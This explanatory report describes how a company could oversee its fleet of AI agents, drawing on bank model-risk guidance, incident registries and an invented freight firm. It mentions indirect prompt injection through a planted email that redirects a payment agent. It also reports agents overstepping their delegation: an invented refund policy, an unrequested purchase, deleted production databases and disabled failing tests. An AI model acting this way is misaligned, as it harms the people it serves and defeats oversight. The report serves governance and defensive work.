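# What a safety officer for a company's fleet of AI agents would actually do

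## AI agents in ordinary companies, how they fail, and three jobs to learn from

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. A chatbot can explain a refund policy, but an agent can also look up the order, issue the refund and write to the customer. Companies that have never trained a model now run agents to answer mail, pay bills, change records and write code. An organisation that uses an AI system in its own work is called a deployer, to distinguish it from the laboratory that trained the model. A deployer's fleet is all the agents it runs or lets act on its behalf, including those it buys from vendors. The agent safety officer ("the officer") is the person in the company answerable for overseeing the safety of the whole fleet. The job has no settled description yet. The closest existing jobs are the fleet safety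 manager at a trucking company, the model risk officer at a bank and the site reliability engineer at an online service.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) drew on talks with online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. In mid-2026, they found that companies mainly used internal agents whose output a person or a program can check, and customer-facing agents confined to narrow, high-volume tasks. Suppliers also build agents into everyday office software, so staff with no technical background get them by default. Few of the organisations consulted deliberately connected their agents to one another.

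Freight is further along, at least by one company's account. The American logistics firm C.H. Robinson (2026) reported in March that hundreds of connected agents handle its pricing, orders, appointments and invoicing. In May, C.H. Robinson (2026) presented slides that also listed agents for choosing carriers and settling accounts, with people handling exceptions.

### An invented freight company

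A hypothetical freight-booking company has 2,000 staff and 300 AI agents. Three of the agents show the range of work they do. An email assistant looks up bookings and drafts replies to customers. Another agent pays carriers, the trucking firms that move the goods. A coding agent repairs the company's software and has access to its production systems, the live systems that run bookings.

Together the 300 agents take 1,000,000 actions every four weeks, or about 36,000 a day. Of these, 20,000 (2%, or roughly 700 a day) are high-consequence actions, meaning they are hard to reverse or they bind the company. Examples are payments, deletions and promises to customers.

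The 2% is an assumption, but there is a real figure to compare it with. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls sampled at random from its customers' traffic. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one visible safeguard. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where a bad edit is often easy to undo. A company that mostly pays carriers and confirms prices could well have a higher share of irreversible calls. The invented company's definition of irreversible is also broader, since a promise can bind a company even if it could later pay to get out of it. Anthropic saw only individual calls, not what happened afterwards, so its percentages could be too high or too low.

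### One payment, step by step

Suppose a carrier sends the invented company an invoice for $2,150, while the booking shows an agreed price of $2,000.

1. The software sends the model a block of text containing its standing instructions, a list of the tools it may call and the new invoice.
2. The model outputs a request for the booking record. The software runs the query and adds the answer to the text: $2,000, delivered on Tuesday.
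3. The model outputs a request to search the company's mail for the shipment number. The search returns a message in which a dispatcher accepts a $150 charge for waiting at the warehouse.
4. The model outputs a request to pay $2,150. The software checks the amount against any limit the company has set, then sends the order to the bank with the company's credential, the digital key by which the bank recognises an authorised instruction.
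5. The bank returns a confirmation. The software adds it to the text, the model outputs a closing note, and the loop ends.

The model produced only text. The surrounding software turned that text into actions, and the bank carried them out because of the credential. Reid and colleagues call the part of the software that runs the loop the "harness" and the part that supplies tools and memory the "scaffold". They do not count a system without the loop as an agent, so their definition excludes a program that sends one prompt and prints one reply.

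A fixed script would have stopped at the $150 gap, but the agent found an explanation and paid. A company would want an agent that can do this, but the same ability can also lead to wrong payments. An outsider could have planted the message the agent found in step 3, perhaps with an instruction to change the carrier's bank details. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Even without an outsider, the model may match the invoice to the wrong shipment, or the loop may pay twice if the bank's confirmation arrives late.

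### What the company controls and what it does not

The company controlled most of what shaped that payment. It decided whether the agent could search mail and whose, how much the agent could spend with its credential, whether a person had to approve payments above some amount, what to log, and which model to use. A company can manage these permissions, data, approvals, records and purchases without any AI researchers.

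The company had no say in how the laboratory trained the model, cannot change its weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), and does not decide when it retires. Under the policy in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers get at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model retires, and requests to the model fail after its retirement date. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it switched the model off on November 30. A company with forty agents on that model had two months to test a replacement for each. Some cloud platforms keep separate schedules for the same models, and Anthropic emails its notices to its own API customers, so a company that rents a finished agent from a supplier may depend on the supplier to pass the news on.

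Behaviour can change with no retirement at all. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about its coding agent in spring 2026 to three changes in the product around the model:

- On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26 it shipped a bug that, once a session had sat idle for an hour, discarded the agent's earlier reasoning at every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its course. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
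- On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short, which cost 3% on one of its evaluations. It removed the line four days later.

The direct connection to the models was unaffected throughout. A company that had kept the same model would still have had a different agent in March than in February. It could have reset the reasoning level, since users could still change it, but it could not have fixed the bug. Anthropic at first had trouble telling the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback, and a customer with a few dozen coding sessions a week would have had less evidence.

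The company also has authority only over its own agents, and the carrier's invoice may come from the carrier's agent. Reid and colleagues point out that a contract or a platform's terms can govern a link between two organisations, but a link to an unknown agent on the open web may have no governance.

### What the public record of failures can support

Outsiders learn how agents fail mainly from news reports, security advisories, court papers and the collections that researchers build from them. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source and merged duplicates to build *The Agent Incident Registry*, released in September 2026. It contains 487 records of events that became public from 2022 on, each with a supporting quotation. They count harm as realised only if a real party suffered a real consequence, so a researcher's proof that an attack would work does not qualify. In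 336 of the records, a generative system (one built on a model that produces text or other content) took the action itself, and 81 of those (24%) involved realised harm. Across the whole registry, 92 failures had no attacker, and 87 of them caused realised harm.

Nobody knows how many agent actions the registry's 487 records were drawn from, so the 24% can't be read as the chance that an agent does damage. The invented company could calculate a failure rate from its own logs. If it found five unauthorised payments among its million actions, the rate would be five per million.

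The numerator has problems too. Of the 487 records, 285 come from researchers who found a weakness and published it, and only five of those 285 involved realised harm. Accidents tend to become public because they hurt someone, and a company whose safeguard stopped a bad deletion has little reason to announce it. So the 24% mostly reflects how many researchers and how many victims published. When Kumar and colleagues removed the ten largest publishers from the 336 records, the share rose to 40%.

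The same problem undermines the comparison between assistants and fully autonomous systems. Harm appears in 8% of the records on assistants and 54% of those on fully autonomous systems, but this gap is weaker evidence against autonomy than it seems. The table uses counts from Kumar and colleagues to show how many of the records in which a generative system acted involved realised harm.

| How the event became public | Assistant | Person approves actions | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
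|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in real use | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Failure with no attacker | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Weakness disclosed responsibly | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
| All | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Disclosures and demonstrations make up 76 of the 83 assistant records but only 26 of the 59 on fully autonomous systems. Among failures with no attacker, all four assistant records involved harm, as did 13 of the 16 fully autonomous ones. Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for the full registry as if each group's records had become public through the same mix of routes. The recalculated shares no longer rose steeply with autonomy. They were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, from assistant to fully autonomous.

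Even with this adjustment, the registry cannot settle whether autonomous systems do more damage. Some of the cells behind the adjusted figures hold one or two records. The adjustment may also remove too much. If accidents become public because they did damage, comparing accidents only with other accidents would hide a real tendency of autonomous systems to do more damage.

The registry is more useful as a guide to what a company should test. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a well-known set of 1,054 security tests for agents. Every test plants an attacker's instruction in material the agent reads, so none covers the kind of failure in the registry's 92 records that involve no attacker. A company that treats agent safety as a branch of cybersecurity will miss the same failures. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products, which they declare as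 a conflict of interest. A second reviewer checked every label but could see the original labels, so the registry has no independent measure of how consistently people would classify these events.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) followed in November 2026 with a larger collection of 695 incidents from two public databases. It sorts them into 12 failure modes, based on what went wrong between the agent and the people using or encountering it. One incident can show several failure modes. The most common, found in 261 incidents, was the agent going beyond what the user had delegated. In 152 incidents, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. Two of the researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents and agreed closely, which is better evidence of consistency than the registry offers.

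Each of the invented company's three agents has a real counterpart in this collection. A support agent at the software firm Cursor, signing as "Sam", told customers about a policy that did not exist, and some reportedly cancelled. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Coding agents deleted live databases at PocketOS and at a company using Replit.

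Wang and colleagues coded 453 incidents as low autonomy, meaning a person was involved in each contribution the agent made, and 242 as high autonomy. All 12 modes occurred at both levels, but at low autonomy the failure was typically a wrong statement that someone could still reject, while at high autonomy it was more often an action that had already taken effect. In 60 cases people saw a problem but had no time to stop it, and 54 of those were high-autonomy. From this they argue that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how the deployer configured the agent as well as on the model.

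If Wang and colleagues are right, much of the officer's work is within the company's control. Their argument is plausible. In the egg purchase, for example, an agent without the power to buy would have returned a list of prices. But the argument rests on comparing cases, and they have not run the experiment they propose, which would vary the configuration while holding the model and task fixed. Their incidents also span 2016 to 2026, and the high-autonomy cases mostly involve newer systems, so autonomy may not be the only reason those cases differ from the rest. The collection also includes voice assistants, companion chatbots and a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, which have little to do with a freight company's agents.

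The two collections overlap (both include the Replit deletion) and count different things, so adding 487 to 695 would be a mistake. Wang and colleagues excluded cases without an actual failure or harm, while more than half of the registry consists of disclosures and demonstrations. Both have almost nothing on failures that companies caught internally, and little on safeguards. In 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources do not describe how any control performed, and Wang and colleagues note that neither of their databases records whether an approval step existed. An officer can take test cases from this material, but the company will need its own logs for evidence of which safeguards work and how often.

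### Three jobs that already do part of this

A fleet safety manager protects a company's drivers, and everyone else on the road, from crashes. The American Society of Safety Professionals' *How to effectively manage motor vehicle fleet safety* recommends ride-alongs, during which the manager notes unsafe habits and then discusses them with the driver. The manager's main power is to take someone off the road. U.S. drug and alcohol testing rules illustrate this power clearly. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Rule 49 CFR Part 40 Section 40.3 Q&A*, an employer's designated representative must exercise the authority to remove an employee from safety-sensitive work, either directly or through someone such as a supervisor. Training slides from the Federal Transit Administration (2026) add that this person can act immediately and often works in human resources, safety or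 operations. Suspending an AI agent is similar, but agents may not differ from one another as drivers do. Reid and colleagues observe that many agents can run from a single specification and share the same flaw, and that the threat of dismissal does not deter them.

A model risk officer protects a bank from losses caused by relying on a wrong or misused model, such as a formula that estimates which borrowers will default. The officer's main power is what the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls effective challenge, which means critical review by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective and the standing to get changes made. The last condition is the most demanding, and without it the business can ignore the reviewer. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so a safety officer for AI agents can apply it only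 by analogy. The analogy is weakest when an agent can act on its own output. A bank's model usually produces an estimate that someone then decides how to use, but the carrier-payment agent can move the money itself.

A site reliability engineer keeps an online service working and protects its users from outages and slowdowns. These engineers assume that some failures will happen and decide in advance how many to tolerate. A service level objective is the target share of events that must go right over a set period. The error budget is the number of failures the target allows, so an objective of 99.9% over a million requests leaves a budget of 1,000. The engineers' main power comes from a prior agreement that a restriction takes effect once the budget is used up, typically a halt to new releases until the service is stable again. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, propose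 extending the budget to the quality of agents' decisions and reducing the agents' autonomy as the budget runs down. That requires someone to recognise bad decisions, which are harder to count than server crashes because they may not produce an error. For example, a payment to the wrong carrier returns the same confirmation as a payment to the right one.

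## Registering agents, ranking their risk and approving them for use

The officer cannot oversee agents that nobody knows about, so the work starts with finding them. The company then records each agent in a register, ranks its risk, tests it, and decides whether to approve it, approve it with limits or refuse it. Large American banks have long handled their statistical models in a similar way, and much of their practice carries over to agents.

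### Finding the agents

In FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook*, the consultants point out that a U.S. Treasury framework for banks assumes a bank already knows where it uses AI. A bank without that list gets stuck at the start. Asking managers is the cheapest way to build one, but managers miss the agents that staff set up without approval and the ones that arrived inside purchased software. Those agents leave other traces:

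- Credentials. An agent needs one to reach the mail, the bank or a database, so the credentials that belong to software rather than people point to most agents working inside the company's own systems.
- Bills and expense claims. Model providers charge for use, and staff who sign up on their own often claim the cost back.
- Supplier contracts and release notes. An agent inside rented booking software may run on the supplier's account and appear on no bill.
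- Network records. Traffic to a model provider can reveal use that the company never paid for.

Comparing two searches gives a rough idea of how many agents both missed. Suppose managers at the invented freight company report 210 agents. A separate search of credentials finds 200, and 150 of those are already on the managers' list. The managers' list therefore includes 75% of the agents found in the credential search. If it includes the same share of the whole fleet, the fleet has 280 agents (210 ÷ 0.75). The two searches found 260 different agents between them, so both missed about 20.

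Biologists count fish this way. The method assumes that the two searches are independent. Here they are not, because both will probably miss an agent that runs on a supplier's credentials, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum. When the invented company goes through its contracts and expense claims, it finds 40 more agents rather than the estimated 20, which brings the total to 300.

The company also needs a rule for what counts as one agent. A workable rule is that copies with the same instructions, tools, permissions and owner share one entry. If someone gives one copy an extra permission, that copy gets its own entry.

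### What a register entry contains

In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, published a framework for the officials who examine banks' use of AI. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what each agent is and isn't for, who or what may start it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it could take, and when a person should review or suspend it. The bank's inventory may link this information to an owner and to arrangements for monitoring and continuity.

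The table adapts that list to the invented company's carrier-payment agent.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of carrier accounts, by name |
| Purpose | Paying carriers' invoices for completed shipments |
| Not for | Advances, refunds or changes to a carrier's bank details |
| Who or what can start it | An arriving invoice, or two named accounts staff |
| Model and surrounding software | Supplier, model version, settings, date of the last change to its instructions |
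| Data and tools | Bookings, the accounts team's mail, payment orders to the bank |
| Limit | $5,000 per payment without approval |
| When a person must step in | Larger payments, new bank accounts, invoices with no matching booking |
| Links | Agents that feed it or depend on it, and others on the same model |
| Risk tier | High, with the scores, the date and the scorer's name |
| Tests and approval | Results, conditions, and the date the approval lapses |
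| Monitoring and fallback | Location of the logs; accounts staff can pay by hand within a day |
| Last confirmed | Date and name |

The owner field has to name a person, not a committee or department. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, proposes a good test, which is whether a bank could name the individual accountable for each agent in its critical processes without first making a phone call.

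Register entries start to go out of date as soon as the company writes them. Owners change jobs, and developers give an agent a tool to solve one problem and then leave it in place. A supplier may replace the model behind a rented agent or change a default setting, as Anthropic did with its coding agent in March 2026. Staff also find new uses for agents. For example, dispatchers may begin using the email assistant to decide what price to offer while the register still lists it as a drafting aid.

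Suppose 5% of entries become wrong in some important way each month. After a year without checks, 46% would be wrong (1 − 0.95¹²), or about 138 of the invented company's 300. With a check every three months, about 43 would be wrong just before each check.

The company can improve the register by filling in fields from live systems instead of forms. The credential system already holds each agent's permissions, and the software that runs the agent holds the model version. The company can also refuse a credential to any agent without a register number, and let the credential lapse if the owner does not reconfirm the entry. The agent can't work without a credential, so its owner will usually complete the form.

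### How banks manage the risk of models

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7, a letter on managing the risk of statistical models, and the OCC published the same guidance as Bulletin 2011-12. It remained the standard reference for 15 years, although the OCC clarified during that time that community banks did not have to validate their models every year, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. As late as October 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, wanted regulators to apply the guidance to AI at nonbank financial firms, which compete with its members.

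On April 17, 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the revised guidance that defines effective challenge. The OCC (2026) withdrew its 2011 bulletin and its handbook on the subject at the same time. The agencies aimed SR 26-2 mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they cannot enforce it. Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

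SR 26-2 covers methods that turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving" and expect banks to govern through their general risk practices. The agencies also planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). SR 26-2 is still worth borrowing for a fleet of agents because it divides the job into parts that a company can assign to people.

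A bank starts with an inventory of its models, the equivalent of the agent register. It then judges how much each model matters. The Federal Reserve calls this materiality and bases it on exposure (how much business depends on the model's output) and purpose (what the bank uses it for). A model that sets reserves for a large mortgage book is material on both counts. The bank also considers inherent risk, which is higher when a model is complex, relies on many assumptions or uses weak data. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to list it, monitor its performance and note what would make it material.

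Validation, the work of finding out whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie, has three parts:

- Conceptual soundness covers the design and the evidence behind it. For a loan-default model, the validator asks why the developers chose these variables and this formula. For the payment agent, the equivalent questions are why it needs to search mail at all and whether a fixed script could do the job.
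- Outcomes analysis compares output with what happened. A bank checks predicted defaults against actual ones, and the freight company can check payments against what it really owed.
- Ongoing monitoring looks for decline as products, customers and markets change. A default model may drift over several quarters, while an agent can change overnight when a supplier edits its instructions.

Conceptual soundness is the hardest part to transfer, because the freight company cannot inspect how the laboratory trained the model. Banks have the same difficulty with models they buy. The Federal Reserve accepts that vendors may withhold code and data, but it still advises banks to learn how these models work and to monitor their results. Where theory helps little, it suggests comparing the model with others. The freight company can do that by running two models on the same invoices.

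The Federal Reserve also recommends assessing risk across all models together, since several can fail at once if they share data, assumptions or methods. This matters even more for agents. If forty of the invented company's agents run on one model, a fault in that model could affect all forty, including those that look harmless individually. The officer should be able to sort the register by model, supplier and data source to spot such clusters immediately.

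### The OCC's framework for examiners

SR 26-2 did not cover agents, and regulators spent the rest of 2026 filling that gap. In May, Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) described early signs that the OCC would issue guidance. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers for state examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). The OCC issued its own framework on November 4 with the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026).

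The title is misleading, because "super intelligence" in this document means ordinary AI. The OCC took the term from a recent executive order and applies it to whatever federal law already called artificial intelligence, along with its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The framework groups sixteen components into six "pillars", with two components appearing in two pillars each.

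| Pillar | Components | What it could mean for the invented payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | It pays invoices for completed shipments and nothing else |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | Someone works out how much it could lose in a day |
| Control | Cybersecurity; privacy and data governance; compliance; model risk management; human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls | A person approves payments above $5,000 |
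| Oversight | Performance monitoring; reporting and transparency; governance and accountability; human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls | The head of carrier accounts answers for it |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Staff can stop it and pay carriers by hand |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Someone outside the accounts team checks that the limit works |

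"Human in the loop" means a person approves an output or action before it takes effect. "Human on the loop" means a person watches while the agent works and can intervene.

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC wrote the framework as a resource for examiners, set no enforceable standards, and does not expect banks to assess themselves by it. The framework is only a month old, so it has no track record. The officer can use it as a checklist from people who inspect financial firms, but it does not show that a company with all sixteen components in place will have fewer accidents.

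The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. A wrong payment is an operational loss whether a clerk or an agent made it. The freight company can do the same. Its finance team already has rules for payment errors, and the officer should make sure those rules cover agents before writing new ones. But the OCC does not ask banks to add up the risk across their uses of AI, so on this point the Federal Reserve's advice on shared faults suits a fleet of agents better.

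The OCC's most useful suggestion is that a bank rank a use of AI by its potential consequences, the transfer of agency (roughly, how much the bank lets the AI decide and do) and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication is not one of the criteria. The OCC's example is a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts. "Agent" here includes a fixed set of rules as well as a language model in a loop.

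### Ranking the three example agents

The OCC's tiering method is only an example, so a freight company has to write its own. The invented company scores each agent from 1 to 3 on the OCC's three criteria. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Score | Consequence (worst likely loss before anyone notices) | Transfer of agency | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under $10,000 | A person acts on the agent's output | A person approves every action first |
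| 2 | $10,000 to $1 million | The agent acts through a few fixed functions | A person watches live and can intervene |
| 3 | Over $1 million, or bookings stop | The agent acts and chooses its own steps across systems | People check only afterwards |

A total of 3 or 4 puts an agent in the low tier, 5 or 6 in the medium tier, and 7 to 9 in the high tier.

| Agent | Consequence | Agency | Oversight | Total | Tier |
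|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant; staff read and send each draft | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Low |
| Email assistant that sends its own replies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | High |
| Carrier-payment agent | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | High |
| Coding agent with access to production | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | High |

The payment agent's consequence score is higher than its $5,000 limit might suggest because the limit applies to each payment, and the same mistake can recur many times before anyone sees it. If the agent makes 8,000 payments every four weeks, averaging $2,000, it makes about 286 payments a day, worth roughly $570,000. If the accounts team checks payments the next morning, a fault that affected every payment could misdirect more than half a million dollars before the check. The oversight score is 3 because nobody sees most of the payments until that check.

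Replacing the agent's language model with a fixed script would leave all three scores unchanged, because the script would move the same money through the same function, with the same check the next day. The email assistant could run on the most capable model available and still score 3, because its drafts have no effect until someone sends them. If the company lets it send replies itself, it moves to the high tier even with the same model and instructions, because it could promise hundreds of customers the wrong rate overnight. The tier therefore depends on how the company has set the agent up, and it has to change when the set-up does.

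Sophistication still matters, but mostly because it affects how often an agent fails and in what way, which is a question for testing. The OCC and the Federal Reserve differ somewhat here, since the Federal Reserve counts complexity towards a model's inherent risk. The OCC's approach seems better for an initial ranking, because the company knows what its payment agent can spend but can only guess how complexity inside a rented model will affect the agent's behaviour. Google's *Applying existing AI/ML model risk management guidance* similarly argues that the use of AI alone should not put a model in a high tier. Google has an interest in that conclusion because it sells AI to banks, but the conclusion is reasonable.

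When scores are added, low scores on other criteria can mask a severe consequence, and the problem gets worse with more criteria. The OCC's framework also mentions reversibility, data sensitivity, explainability and links to other systems, among other factors, and with nine criteria a single 3 would barely change the total. A simple fix is to put any agent that scores 3 for consequence in at least the medium tier, and in the high tier if it can act without a person.

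The oversight score can also be too low, because the human review it counts may not happen. If staff send every draft without reading it, the email assistant is in effect sending its own mail and should score a 7. An owner who wants quick approval has a reason to score the agent low, so someone else should do the scoring.

Ranking the agents is worth the effort because review time is scarce. Suppose the invented company spends one hour reviewing each of its 200 low-tier agents, eight hours on each of its 75 medium-tier agents and 60 hours on each of its 25 high-tier agents. The total is 2,300 hours, a little over one person's working year. Giving all 300 agents the 60-hour review would take 18,000 hours, or about ten people working for a year.

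### What tests can show before an agent starts work

A language model can give different outputs for the same input, so one successful run is weak evidence. An agent that mishandles a particular invoice one time in five will pass a single test of it 80% of the time, but will pass five runs in a row only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Repeating a case shows how much the agent varies on that case, but not how it handles other invoices, so 30 invoices run ten times each are much weaker evidence than 300 different invoices run once each.

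An agent that passes every test can still make mistakes in use. If it makes no errors in n independent cases, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 test invoices without an error, the payment agent's error rate could therefore be as high as 1%, or 80 wrong payments among the 8,000 it makes every four weeks. Lowering that limit to less than one wrong payment every four weeks would take more than 24,000 test cases without an error.

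A shadow run is an easy way to test an agent on many real cases. For four weeks the agent processes every invoice and records what it would pay, while staff continue to make the payments. The company then compares the agent's decisions with theirs. If the agent makes no errors in 8,000 cases, the ceiling on its likely error rate falls to about three wrong payments every four weeks. When the agent and the clerk disagree, somebody has to find out which was right, and sometimes it will be the agent. The comparison won't reveal errors that both make.

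Ordinary invoices rarely contain the situations that cause serious trouble, so testers have to plant them. Tests for the payment agent would include a duplicate invoice, a late bank confirmation, a charge that belongs to another shipment, and an email with a hidden instruction to change a carrier's bank details. Some tests should also give the agent opportunities to exceed what the user has delegated, which was the most common failure in Wang and colleagues' collection and involved no attacker. The error rate on planted cases shows how well the agent handles a known danger, but the company cannot use it to forecast losses without also knowing how often that danger comes up.

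The strongest evidence comes from testing the software around the model. If the $5,000 limit is ordinary code outside the model, and the agent has no other route to the bank, a tester can submit payments of $4,999, $5,000 and $5,001 and confirm that the software holds back only the last. The result does not depend on what the model outputs, so it remains valid when the supplier changes the model. An instruction in the agent's prompt to stay within the limit does not provide the same assurance. The officer should therefore base as many safety claims as possible on code.

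The coding agent is harder to test because its task is open-ended. Nobody can list every repair it might attempt, and most faults have several good fixes. Testers can instead check the system after each task to see whether the agent deleted records, touched files outside its assignment or switched off a failing test. They can have the agent repair hundreds of old faults in a copy of the production systems and run these checks each time. The copy will differ from the real systems in important ways, such as the credentials the agent can reach, so a clean result supports little more than a limited trial.

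### Approval, limits and refusal

For a low-tier agent, the owner can complete the entry and a short set of tests, and the officer checks a sample. Higher-tier agents need a reviewer who did not build the agent and does not depend on its launch. At these tiers the company needs effective challenge, which requires expertise, independence and standing.

Suppose the head of carrier accounts wants the payment agent running before the holiday rush. A reviewer delays the bank's confirmation in 50 test cases, and in three of them the agent pays twice. The reviewer needed expertise to find the fault, since they had to know that confirmations sometimes arrive late. They also needed independence to report it, because someone whose bonus depended on the launch might have called three cases out of 50 acceptable. Finally, they need enough standing to hold the launch until the software refuses a second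 payment against the same invoice number. If they can only write a memo, the agent may go live with the fault.

Reviewers do not need a separate department. The Federal Reserve holds that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review, not on the reviewers' place in the organisation. At a company of 2,000 people, an engineer from another team may do it well if the officer will back unwelcome findings. The record of decisions offers a rough check on the reviews. If reviewers have looked at 100 agents in the top two tiers and never changed or refused one, the review may be a formality, unless the builders are exceptionally good.

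The invented company approves the email assistant on condition that staff send every message. It approves the payment agent with limits, including the $5,000 ceiling, the block on duplicate payments and a rule that the agent can pay only into accounts already on file. It lets the coding agent into production to find and repair faults, but refuses its owner's request to let it delete live data without an engineer's approval. When the company refuses a request, it should say what evidence would change the decision. Otherwise the owner may well build the agent anyway and leave it off the register.

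Sometimes a company needs to use an agent before its review is complete. The Federal Reserve allows banks to use a model before validation is complete, but says they should pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected, and consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. A company can also set an expiry date on an agent's temporary approval, so that the approval ends automatically if nobody finishes the review.

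### Whether validation can keep up

Critics doubt that a process built for stable models can work for agents. Roval AI writes in *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post on the April guidance: "Agents do not produce estimates. They produce actions." A validator can check a predicted default rate against actual defaults, but for an action has to ask whether the agent had authority to take it, whether anyone can undo it and whether it stayed within bounds. Roval AI accepts that model governance (roles, accountability, policies and independent audit) transfers well to agents, but argues that model validation does not.

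The problem is worse when agents change quickly. Anthropic changed its coding agent in spring 2026, so a customer that began a six-week validation on March 1 would have finished with a different product from the one it started testing.

The criticism is right about a certificate that declares a model accurate and remains valid for a year, but it goes too far when applied to validation as a whole. The Federal Reserve already ties the timing of validation to how often a model changes and counts ongoing monitoring as part of validation. The OCC's framework allows the scope and frequency of reviews to reflect varying outputs and continuously updated models. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need. A company can also test an agent's authority and bounds, often more conclusively than its accuracy,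 because much of the answer lies in code that the company controls, such as a working $5,000 limit that stays in force when the model changes.

The evidence about the model's behaviour no longer holds after a change, so the company has to retest each time. Automation makes this practical, since a set of 300 saved cases can run overnight. That test would catch a large fall, such as from 90% of cases handled correctly to 70%, but would probably miss a small one. One of Anthropic's changes lowered an evaluation score by 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 87%, a company would need about 1,800 fresh cases before the change and as many after it. Few companies will build test sets that large for every agent, so most will have to look for small declines in the agents' daily work after approval.

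The case for validation is strongest for agents with a narrow task and hard limits, such as the carrier-payment agent. It is weaker for the coding agent, which needs broad access to be useful and whose safety depends more on how the model uses that access. The officer should approve less at a time for an agent like this, and for a shorter period, even if it scores better on tests than the payment agent.

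## Granting, restricting and withdrawing an agent's permissions

An approval takes effect through permissions, such as the credential that lets the invented company's payment agent pay carriers. The company should adjust permissions as it learns how an agent behaves, and remove them when the agent's work ends. Trucking companies manage drivers in much the same way. Most of a fleet safety manager's work has a usable equivalent for agents, though the comparison is weakest when many agents run on the same model.

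### A file for each driver and each agent

An American trucking company must keep a qualification file on every driver it employs. The file includes the job application, driving records, a medical certificate, and proof of a road test or an accepted equivalent, according to *General requirements for driver qualification files* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The company keeps the file for as long as the driver works there and for three years afterward, although it can discard some items earlier.

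Drivers also have a history that the company can check. eCFR's *Application for employment* requires applicants to list their accidents and traffic convictions from the past three years, and the company must ask previous employers about accidents. At least once every 12 months, the company obtains the driving record again and checks that the driver still qualifies.

An agent's register entry describes what the agent is and what it may do. The agent's file should add its history: test results; changes to its model, instructions or tools; and any restriction or suspension, with the name of the person who lifted it. It should also record breaches and near misses. A breach is an action outside what the agent was authorised to do, whether or not harm followed. A near miss is a breach or failure that a control or luck stopped before it did harm.

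Unlike a driver, an agent has no previous employer the company can ask about its record. Its supplier can report how the product performed for other customers, but those customers gave it different tools and permissions, and the supplier wants to make the sale. An agent can also change overnight, so the company should update its file at every change rather than once a year. A clean record is less useful for an agent than for a driver, because an agent's behavior under one model is weak evidence of how it will behave under the next.

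### Credentials of its own

Truck drivers hold licences for particular groups of vehicles. According to eCFR's *Commercial motor vehicle groups*, Group A covers heavy combinations, such as a tractor with a large trailer, and Group B covers heavy single vehicles. Group C covers smaller vehicles that carry hazardous materials or are built for 16 or more people. Drivers generally have to take new tests to change groups, but a Group A driver with the right endorsements can also drive vehicles in Groups B and C.

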